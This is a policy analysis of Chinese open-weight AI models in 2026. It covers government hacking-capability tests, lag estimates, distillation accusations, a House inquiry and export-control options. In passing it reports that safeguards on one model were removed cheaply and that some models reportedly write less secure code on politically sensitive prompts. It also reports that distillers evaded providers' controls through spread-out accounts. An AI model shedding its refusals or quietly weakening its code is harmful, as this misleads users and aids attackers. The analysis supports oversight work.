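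UK AISI used three new simulated networks with better security than its earlier ones. One, called Doing Life, represents a small company that has followed basic official guidance. Every machine is up to date and runs antivirus software, and weaker login methods are switched off. K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model completed the hardest network, Zero Energy.

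Ten attempts are too few to distinguish two models this close. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and two in ten with a rate from about 3% to 56%. The models also performed comparably on the other two networks, which makes UK AISI's conclusion more convincing than these numbers alone would.

The set-up was fair in most respects. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that both models worked in the same agent, with the same standard security tools and no internet access. UK AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards but used K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offered it through an API, and K3.1 Pro refused nothing. The test shows that the two models have similar abilities, but it doesn't show that their ordinary users would get similar help.

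Each successful run cost about $42. Running the downloaded weights privately is harder because few criminals own hardware that can hold K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot's Kimi site describes as a "3T-class" model, with roughly three trillion parameters. They could rent the machines or use a hosting company that does little to vet its customers, and the Japanese institute mentioned reports of attackers running open-weight models on hijacked cloud accounts.

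UK AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" since July while the ability available to everyone had risen. Mythos 5 came out about four months before K3.1 Pro and about five months before K3.1 Pro's weights. The five-month figure is better for judging misuse, because Moonshot could have cut off a customer until the weights were released in November. Both figures are shorter than the lag of almost seven months UK AISI found for GLM-5.2 on a simulated network, but the networks were different, so this is only weak evidence that open-weight models are catching up at long attacks.

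### Why the estimates run from three months to eight

The published estimates look inconsistent until they are lined up by model and by type of test.

| Source and date | Open-weight model | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, July | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI, July | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Attack on a network | More than 7 months |
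| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Attack on a network | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, September | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, autumn | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| UK AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Attacks on three networks | About 4 months (5 to the weights) |
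| Sebastian Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days |

CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag is compatible with UK AISI's estimate of four to seven months. CAISI's estimate was for V4's general ability, averaged over five domains that included abstract reasoning and mathematics. When CAISI measured cyber separately, for GLM-5.2, it found a lag of four months, the same as UK AISI found on its short tasks. CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, while UK AISI compares open-weight models with closed-weight ones, but this makes little difference in practice because the leading open-weight models were Chinese and the leading closed-weight ones were American.

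Chinese models' cyber lag became clearly shorter than their general lag only with Z.ai's models. In CAISI's May tests, the hacking exercises were one of V4's worst results. UK AISI found that V4 was more than seven months behind on the simulated network, which is fairly consistent with CAISI's figure of eight months.

The two estimates for GLM-5.3 are harder to reconcile, since both are about cyber. CAISI's figure is about four months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's cyber index and found that GLM-5.3 scored where closed models had been six to seven months earlier. The organisations used different sets of benchmarks, and the April jump may have magnified a small difference in scores. If GLM-5.3 is judged slightly better than Mythos Preview, it matches a model released in April, four months before it. If it is judged slightly worse, the closest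 match is an older model, such as Opus 4.6 from February, and the lag becomes six months.

For the same reason, the gap in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. If closed models improve faster than before, an open-weight model that stays four months behind falls further behind in what it can do. Defenders would still have four months to prepare, but for more dangerous attacks.

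*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest estimate in the table. Raschka measured how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December he put China's K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. By this measure the American open-weight model trailed the Chinese one by almost three months, which is awkward for a policy of promoting American open models. Raschka's estimate of three months may be shorter than CAISI's eight because Chinese developers have caught up a good deal since spring, or only because he used a different measure. A CAISI assessment of K3.1 Pro on its own scale would help to settle this.

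CAISI appears to have published no such assessment, and none of any other model since 17 September. The first government results for the open-weight model that is strongest at hacking came from Britain. The lack of published assessments is consistent with the November report that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, though it may still be giving results to other officials.

### From announcement to assessment

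The five assessments that CAISI published between December 2025 and September 2026 took anywhere from one week to five.

| Model | Announced | Weights public | Assessment published | Days from announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 (22 to completion) |
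| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | About 28 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 34 |

CAISI's turnaround times have varied with no steady trend, partly because its assessments differ in scope. It took 31 days to publish results for GLM-5.2 on general ability, cyber, hijacking, jailbreaks and biology, and seven days to publish two cyber tests of K3. But the GLM-5.3 assessment was also about cyber and took 34 days. If CAISI waited for the weights, which it did not do with K3, testing and publication took about 20 of those days.

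Whether this is fast enough depends on what officials want to do with the result, but it is too slow to influence a release. Z.ai's delay gave governments a rare opportunity, because for two weeks nobody could download a model that its own developer was calling dangerous. If CAISI had assessed GLM-5.3 as quickly as it assessed K3, it would have published a week before the weights came out. It published about three weeks after them, when officials could only warn people and limit how the model was used.

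It is also slow compared with how often new models appear. Within 59 days, GLM-5.2, K3 and GLM-5.3 each became the most capable open-weight model for hacking. The full report on GLM-5.2 came out the day after K3 launched. The Japanese institute had the same problem. On 2 October it reported, based on tests of GLM-5.2, that advanced attack-writing ability had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. GLM-5.3 had been public for about a month by then, and four weeks after the report the institute published results that overturned its conclusion.

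Defenders can manage with slower reports on open-weight models if officials test closed models promptly. Mythos Preview's capabilities in April were a warning of what attackers might be able to download later in the year, and a hospital or water company that acted on it had about four months to prepare. That time had run out when CAISI confirmed that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level. Officials still learned from the assessment how long the warning period had been, which helps them judge how long the next one will be.

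### Assessments within 72 hours

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has proposed assessments within 72 hours. It regards Chinese AI as a serious and growing threat to national security, and in *Red Lines* (2026) it counted at least seven Chinese developers with formidable models.

The computing would fit, at least for a narrow test. The Japanese institute's test of GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench took about 74 hours of recorded working time and cost an estimated $679 in fees. Testers could shorten the run by doing several tasks at once. Checking that the results are right takes longer than the computing.

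In the institute's first attempt, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 out of 16, far below GLM-5.2's 2.80. Staff read the records and found that GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks, so the low score was not evidence that the model was nearly harmless. They changed three settings that governed how the test software handled the model's earlier reasoning, and the score rose to 8.34. GLM-5.2's score also rose, from 2.80 to 3.37, or 3.5 percentage points. That increase is larger than the unexplained difference between CAISI's two July scores for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark, so a change of settings could also explain that difference.

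A false low score is probably the worst mistake a rapid test can make, since officials would worry less about a model that criminals were already downloading. But this error was easy to notice, because Z.ai had published a score of about 8.70 on the same benchmark. A result of 0.61 should have quickly made any tester suspicious. CAISI's usual check, which uses science and mathematics questions, would not have revealed a fault in how the model worked as an agent. Reproducing one agent benchmark would be a better check, and three days may be enough time to do it.

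Other parts of an assessment are harder to speed up. Irregular discovered how much GLM-5.3 relied on memory by reviewing records of its work with an AI agent's help. Tests of long attacks must be repeated many times before the success rate is reliable. Tests of hijacking, biology and political content each need different specialists, and CAISI's six teams are small. If the seven developers in CNAS's count each released a major model every two months, there would be a new 72-hour deadline about every nine days.

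The sensible version of the proposal is to publish a provisional result on one or two dangers within days, clearly labelled as provisional, and a full assessment some weeks later. CAISI published a preliminary result for K3 but appears not to have followed it with a full one. Without full assessments, officials would have only quick cyber scores and could not tell whether a model is safe to use as an agent.

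A deadline would also have to cover publication, or the Commerce Department could hold back quick results for months, as it reportedly did with DeepSeek's R1.

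## Autumn 2026: finding out where Chinese models are used, and what to do about it

Even if officials had an assessment of a new model within three days, they would not know who was running it. CAISI can download an open-weight model and measure its abilities, but nobody keeps a list of who else has a copy. A company can train the weights further on its own data, give the result a new name and build it into a product. It doesn't have to tell the original developer, and its customers may never find out where the model came from.

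Alibaba, for example, published Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, which interprets pictures and video. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained it further to caption videos and released the result as Tarsier2-Recap-7b. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reports that ByteDance's version was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025. Its name doesn't show that it is based on an Alibaba model. CAISI's results for an original model also apply only roughly to such derivatives, because further training can add abilities or weaken safeguards.

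### Counting derivatives

Luong put the number of Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face at more than 100,000, the most for any model family. In a chart of popular models, Luong counted as derivatives all versions that developers had uploaded back to the site, including models with further training, adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a model), merged models, and compressed copies.

If the total follows the same definition, it is a poor measure of how widely the models are used. A hundred people could each upload a compressed copy of one model, which would add a hundred derivatives but possibly no new users. The count also leaves out private versions, such as a copy of Qwen that a company customises and keeps to itself, and these are the ones officials most want to know about. Counting rules can also change the totals a lot. Luong found 337 Chinese open models in Epoch AI's data for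 the end of 2025, while the Chinese government had claimed 1,509 that July.

Luong also cited a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who estimated that 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models. This is one investor's rough guess, so it shows only that the practice is common among the start-ups the investor meets.

Chinese models are popular by other measures too. A House inquiry found that they accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading site for open models over the past year. On OpenRouter, the three models that processed the most tokens in October were all Chinese, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). But download counts have the same weaknesses here as they did for Kimi K2 Thinking, and officials can't identify users from any of these figures.

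### What three companies told the House

To identify users of Chinese models, the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House's select committee on China asked companies directly. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, wrote on 29 April 2026 to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. According to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026), the chairmen asked how the companies used Chinese models, why they had chosen them, and what contact they'd had with the developers. The chairmen wrote to the delivery company DoorDash in July.

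Over seven months the committees collected company documents, written answers and records of internal evaluations. They also held closed meetings with agencies, businesses and researchers, and received classified briefings. On 20 November they published the results in *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a 50-page report with a classified annex.

Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American providers' servers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). An assistant that uses them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Airbnb told Reuters that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models". Both accounts could be true, since a large company may use AI for many things besides customer support.

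DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models in what it considered a "non-trivial" way, meaning each had cost at least $5,000 to run. DoorDash evidently keeps good records, so a company can find out which models it uses even though the government can't see this from outside.

Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in Cursor, on a model from Moonshot AI. The public learned this only when an independent developer identified the underlying model. A government tester using Cursor as an ordinary customer could have measured how well Composer 2 writes code without discovering that it was built on Moonshot's model.

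Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a continuing commercial agreement with one. Officials who trace foreign technology through payments, contracts or customs records would therefore have found nothing. The committees called the three companies illustrative. At least two of them were already publicly linked to Chinese models when the inquiry began, so their answers can't show what share of American companies uses such models.

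The chairmen reached five main findings:

1. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of this use is hard to track.
2. Companies choose them because they are cheap, easy to customise and close to the best models in performance, and the US has no open-weight alternative that competes on both price and performance.
3. Much of the apparent Chinese progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, and American companies help to supply the training data.
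4. The Chinese government deliberately uses open-weight models to make other countries dependent on China, and developers have begun to charge for them.
5. The risks are growing as the models become more capable, and ordinary evaluations may miss differences in their behaviour and security.

The company records support the first two findings well. The fourth depends partly on what Beijing intends. The chairmen quoted an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI system with "international influence". They also quoted researchers at a state academy who described using cheap technology exports to create lasting dependence. Luong left open whether China had chosen openness as a strategy or adapted to its shortage of advanced chips. Moonshot's licence for K3 requires large hosting companies to negotiate terms, which fits the finding that developers have begun to charge.

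To support the fifth finding, the chairmen cited researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the request mentioned a politically sensitive topic. An ordinary coding benchmark would miss this because its tasks would not normally mention such topics. To detect it, evaluators would have to give a model the same programming task with and without the sensitive topic and compare the code.

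The chairmen also reported that cutting the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest open-weight model from about 95% to between 3 and 6% had cost an estimated $4,400. They cited South Korea as a warning of the harm such models can do. Over a few days in late September and early October, someone broke into several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

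### What "Know What Is Running" would require

The chairmen made 12 recommendations, grouped under headings such as "Know What Is Running". Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the recommendations include an AI bill of materials and a standard for recording where a model came from. A bill of materials lists a product's components. For Cursor, it would presumably name Composer 2 and the Moonshot model underneath it. The standard would give suppliers a common way to record a model's origins, including any training they had added.

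Such records would make CAISI's assessments much more useful. If CAISI found a serious flaw in a particular version of Qwen, officials could warn every company that had listed it. Now they can only publish a general warning and hope the affected companies read it. The chairmen also recommended that the government evaluate Chinese models systematically.

But a supplier can list only what it knows. If a firm conceals the origin of the model in its customer-service tool, a software company that buys the tool will unknowingly pass on the omission. Buyers of a closed product also can't inspect its weights to check the list. The records would therefore depend on honest declarations and penalties for false ones.

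Government contracts are one way to enforce such a requirement. Bynum's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed adding an AI bill of materials to the Pentagon's purchasing rules. It would bar the Pentagon from signing, renewing or extending certain contracts, presumably those whose suppliers failed to provide one.

The Treasury and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy considered a simpler approach, which would require companies to post on their websites that they use Chinese models, three people told Reuters. The two offices wanted to discourage use without imposing restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. In November it was not clear whether the idea had much support.

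A public notice would tell Airbnb's customers that the company uses Qwen, but officials would also need to know the version and the purpose to judge the risk. A company that bought Cursor might not realise it had anything to disclose. Publicity meant to embarrass companies would also give them a reason to interpret the rule narrowly. If officials mainly want accurate records, confidential reporting might work better.

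### Training on American models' answers

Officials also want to know where the abilities of Chinese models come from. One possible source is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends many questions to a strong model, called the teacher, and saves the answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to give similar answers. The student can learn much of what the teacher does in the areas the questions cover, and its developer doesn't need the teacher's weights.

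On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the companies had sent millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models and received billions of tokens in return, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. They said the campaigns had begun by late 2024 and thought the Chinese government probably knew about them.

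The agencies called distillation a legitimate technique. DeepSeek has used it on its own R1 to produce smaller models, some based on Qwen. The agencies objected to how the six companies had obtained the answers. They described requests spread over many accounts and sent through cloud providers, resellers and grey-market services called "transfer stations", partly to get around the American companies' controls.

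These methods suggest that American developers need to look for patterns across accounts and share information with the cloud companies and resellers that carry their traffic, because a company that examines each account separately could miss a campaign spread over thousands of them. In an April memo about distillation, the president's science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already promised that the administration would share intelligence about the campaigns with American AI companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

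In October Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to distil its models and described some defences. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, Anthropic stopped users from editing the history of a conversation, which made it harder to extract a model's reasoning.

The public evidence for the accusation comes mainly from American agencies and from companies that compete with the accused. The Chinese embassy had called the April accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. But the agencies named the American models that they said each company had targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. American developers can check such claims against their own records of requests. The evidence that large-scale distillation took place therefore seems fairly strong, even though outsiders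 can't examine those records.

According to CyberScoop, the agencies went further and wrote that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. This claim is harder to establish. Luong reports that Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max on 36 trillion tokens. Even if the six companies had obtained 100 billion tokens of answers from American models between them, that would be less than 0.3% of the training data for that one model.

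However, developers can use a fairly small number of excellent answers in post-training, and post-training accounted for all of GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2. Billions of tokens of worked solutions from the best American models could be very valuable at that stage.

Chinese developers have also produced ideas of their own. Luong credits DeepSeek with popularising large mixture-of-experts models among open developers. These models save computing by using only the relevant part of their weights for each token. Chinese developers buy training data openly too, and the chairmen cited a Forbes report that American data-labelling companies earn about $500 million a year from these sales. The chairmen call Beijing's method of catching up "stolen intelligence", but that is at best a partial explanation.

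### How distillation affects the meaning of a score

Where a model's ability came from doesn't matter to officials worried about misuse. If GLM-5.3 can turn a known flaw into a working attack, so can a criminal who downloads it, whether Z.ai developed that ability independently or copied it from Claude.

The origin matters much more when officials use the scores to predict what China will do next. A developer that depends on American models for training data has to wait for each new one before copying it, so the lag in months would partly measure how long copying takes. If American companies blocked the copying, the lag might grow without any drop in Chinese researchers' talent or funding.

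For the same reason, a short lag doesn't prove that chip controls have failed. The controls make it harder to train a strong model from scratch, but distillation may reduce the computing power a developer needs. An official who looked only at CAISI's estimate of the lag might conclude that China had enough chips, when Chinese developers had found a way to use fewer.

Kratsios argued in his memo that distilled abilities might not hold up over time. A distilled model may do well on the kinds of question its developer copied and badly on others. V4's results are consistent with this. It came close to Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-bench Verified but trailed it by 16 points on the secret PortBench. But Lambert's explanation, that Chinese developers train their models on cheaper copies of the usual environments, fits these results equally well. CAISI's tests can show that a skill is narrow but not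 how the model acquired it.

Kratsios's argument is in some tension with the chairmen's warning that Chinese models are now close to the frontier. The two are compatible if copying gives Chinese developers strong abilities in important areas such as hacking but leaves them dependent on continued access. Officials could test this by watching whether the next generation of Chinese models falls further behind now that access is becoming harder. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported that American companies and the government were both clamping down on methods that Chinese developers had long relied on. A wider lag would support the claim of dependence, though new limits on chips could also be the cause.

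### What the administration has done and what it has only considered

Officials and members of Congress have used the findings on capability and use to argue for various measures. By early December 2026, the government had done much more to restrict what Chinese developers could get from America than to restrict Americans' use of Chinese models.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Z.ai on the Entity List | Done in January 2025, before President Trump took office |
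| Warning that names six developers for distillation | Issued in September 2026 |
| Limits on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips | Issued in November 2026 |
| Entity List for more Chinese AI developers | Considered in 2025 and 2026 |
| Sanctions on developers that distil American models | Treasury Secretary raised the possibility in July 2026 |
| Liability for American companies that host Chinese models | Reportedly considered in summer 2026 |
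| Public disclosure by companies that use Chinese models | Under discussion in November 2026 |

The Entity List names foreign companies that American suppliers may not sell controlled goods or technology to without a licence. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had examined in 2025 whether to add several Chinese AI developers, and described this as a way to block American access to their technology. But a listing does not stop Americans from downloading a company's weights, because a download is not an export to the company. Z.ai was already on the list when it released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Americans could download both. A listing may still worry lawyers at cautious companies, and it makes chips harder for the developer to get.

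In July 2026 the administration seemed certain to add more Chinese companies, according to Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026). Zhou reported that it had taken no such action over distillation by mid-October, and Reuters wrote in November that officials had stopped short of punishing Chinese AI companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said sanctions were possible if the government found companies guilty of stealing intellectual property through distillation. Representative Bill Huizenga proposed a bill that would direct the government to identify such companies and consider sanctions, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026).

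Unlike these proposals, the November chip rule took effect. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule restricts sales of American AI chips to independent data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. It addresses a weakness in the earlier controls, which stopped Chinese companies from buying the chips but not from renting them abroad.

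Procurement limits are the main restriction on the use of Chinese models. Some federal agencies and several states have banned DeepSeek from government devices, according to SecurityWeek, and the 2026 defence law restricts it too. But a rule that names one developer doesn't cover the others. Reuters reported in September that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations, although the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology.

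The chairmen want to bar all Chinese models from federal systems and contractors' work for the government, with a narrow procedure for exceptions. They also want to bar these models from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. The rule would have to define "Chinese model". If a contractor used Composer 2, an American derivative of a Chinese model, to write software for an agency, the rule would apply only if it covered such derivatives. If it did, the contractor would need a reliable bill of materials to comply.

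The administration and Congress also want better American open models. President Trump's AI Action Plan encouraged them in 2025. In September 2026 Congress advanced a bill to promote their use and publicise the risks of Chinese models, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). On 20 November the chairmen asked the president to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computers and to have agencies use their products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

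This request follows from the committees' second finding. If companies choose Chinese models because no American model is as good for the price, few will switch because of warnings alone. Existing American options include Nvidia's Nemotron and Meta's Muse Glimmer. In the independent ranking the committees used, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

### Whether Chinese models are another Huawei

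Garbarino and Moolenaar compare Chinese models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that this equipment threatened American networks, but carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. The chairmen think the problem will be worse with AI, because a renamed model inside someone else's software is harder for officials to find than a radio on a tower.

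They are right that models are harder to find, but replacing one is often easier. DoorDash told the committees that it could move most of its uses of Chinese models to other models almost immediately. The exception was a model embedded in a larger system, which might take up to six months to replace. That is expensive for a company, but it doesn't require sending workers up towers to replace equipment.

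The risks also differ. A telecoms supplier may service its equipment for years and could use that access to spy or cause disruption. Moonshot has no such access to weights that an American company runs on its own servers, and it can't switch them off. The customer depends on Moonshot mainly for the next version, which may come with a higher price or a stricter licence. Moolenaar told Reuters that risks remain even when companies run the models on their own infrastructure. The possibility of insecure code and CAISI's hijacking tests of DeepSeek's models both support his claim.

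Supporters of open models point to competition and to the privacy and research benefits that the White House had recognised in its AI Action Plan. A company that can download a good model doesn't have to pay the prices OpenAI and Anthropic charge. The media company Thomson Reuters, for example, uses a Qwen model that it says it has "substantially retrained" and runs entirely on its own infrastructure. Even the chairmen recognised the commercial advantages in their letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026).

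Lawfare reported that more than 230 technology companies and organisations, along with Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models. Some signatories have an obvious interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that run these models and both Nvidia and Meta publish their own. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours a tougher policy on China, told Smalley that companies will always ignore security to save money upfront. Airbnb's decision to use American hosts suggests that "always" is too strong, but a company has little reason to pay to reduce risks that fall on others.

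The arguments about competition and privacy are strongest for ordinary uses such as customer support, where a company can test a model on its own work and limit which systems it can access. They don't address misuse by criminals, who can download GLM-5.3 whether or not DoorDash uses it, and barring American companies from using the model would not stop anyone abroad from using it. Measures against dependence and measures against misuse therefore need separate justifications, and the chairmen's comparison with Huawei tends to obscure this.

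### Where controls can still work

Khawam (2026) pointed out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once weights are public, export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a place where a government can stop something because it has to pass through a few companies the government can reach.

In a June directive to Anthropic, the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could have access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the US. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers. The directive left open whether using a model on someone else's server legally counts as an export. It worked because Anthropic held the only weights and ran the service. No letter to Z.ai could have a similar effect on GLM-5.3 now that its weights are public.

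American export law is also poorly suited to controlling Chinese models, because their weights enter the US rather than leave it. Even BIS's 2025 export rule exempted published weights. An article in Just Security argued that export controls on open models would be easy to get around and might damage American innovation and influence. It recommended basing the way each model is released on its particular risks. That is sensible advice for American developers, but it does little to help Washington deal with models from Moonshot or Alibaba.

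Before a Chinese developer publishes a model, the US can limit the developer's supply of chips and its access to American models for distillation. These measures may slow the next model, but they don't affect models already released. After publication, the most promising option is to restrict hosting. Most American users would have to get a model as large as Kimi K3 through a cloud company, and the government could order cloud companies to stop offering it or make them liable for harm. This could reduce commercial use considerably, but an attacker could still rent machines abroad.

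Hosting will become a less useful chokepoint if capable models get smaller. *China's AI Heist* describes open-weight models moving from data centres to laptops and phones, where they can write code and act for a user without sending data to a remote server. Luong expects small, specialised models to matter most in industry, and many Qwen derivatives fit that description. Officials could still set conditions on government purchases, but they could not realistically enforce rules on every laptop.

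Unlike Washington, the Chinese government can order a Chinese developer not to publish a model. Uren wrote that in July 2026 Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. If it adopted them, fewer powerful models might reach criminals, but American companies that had built products on Chinese models could lose access to later versions.
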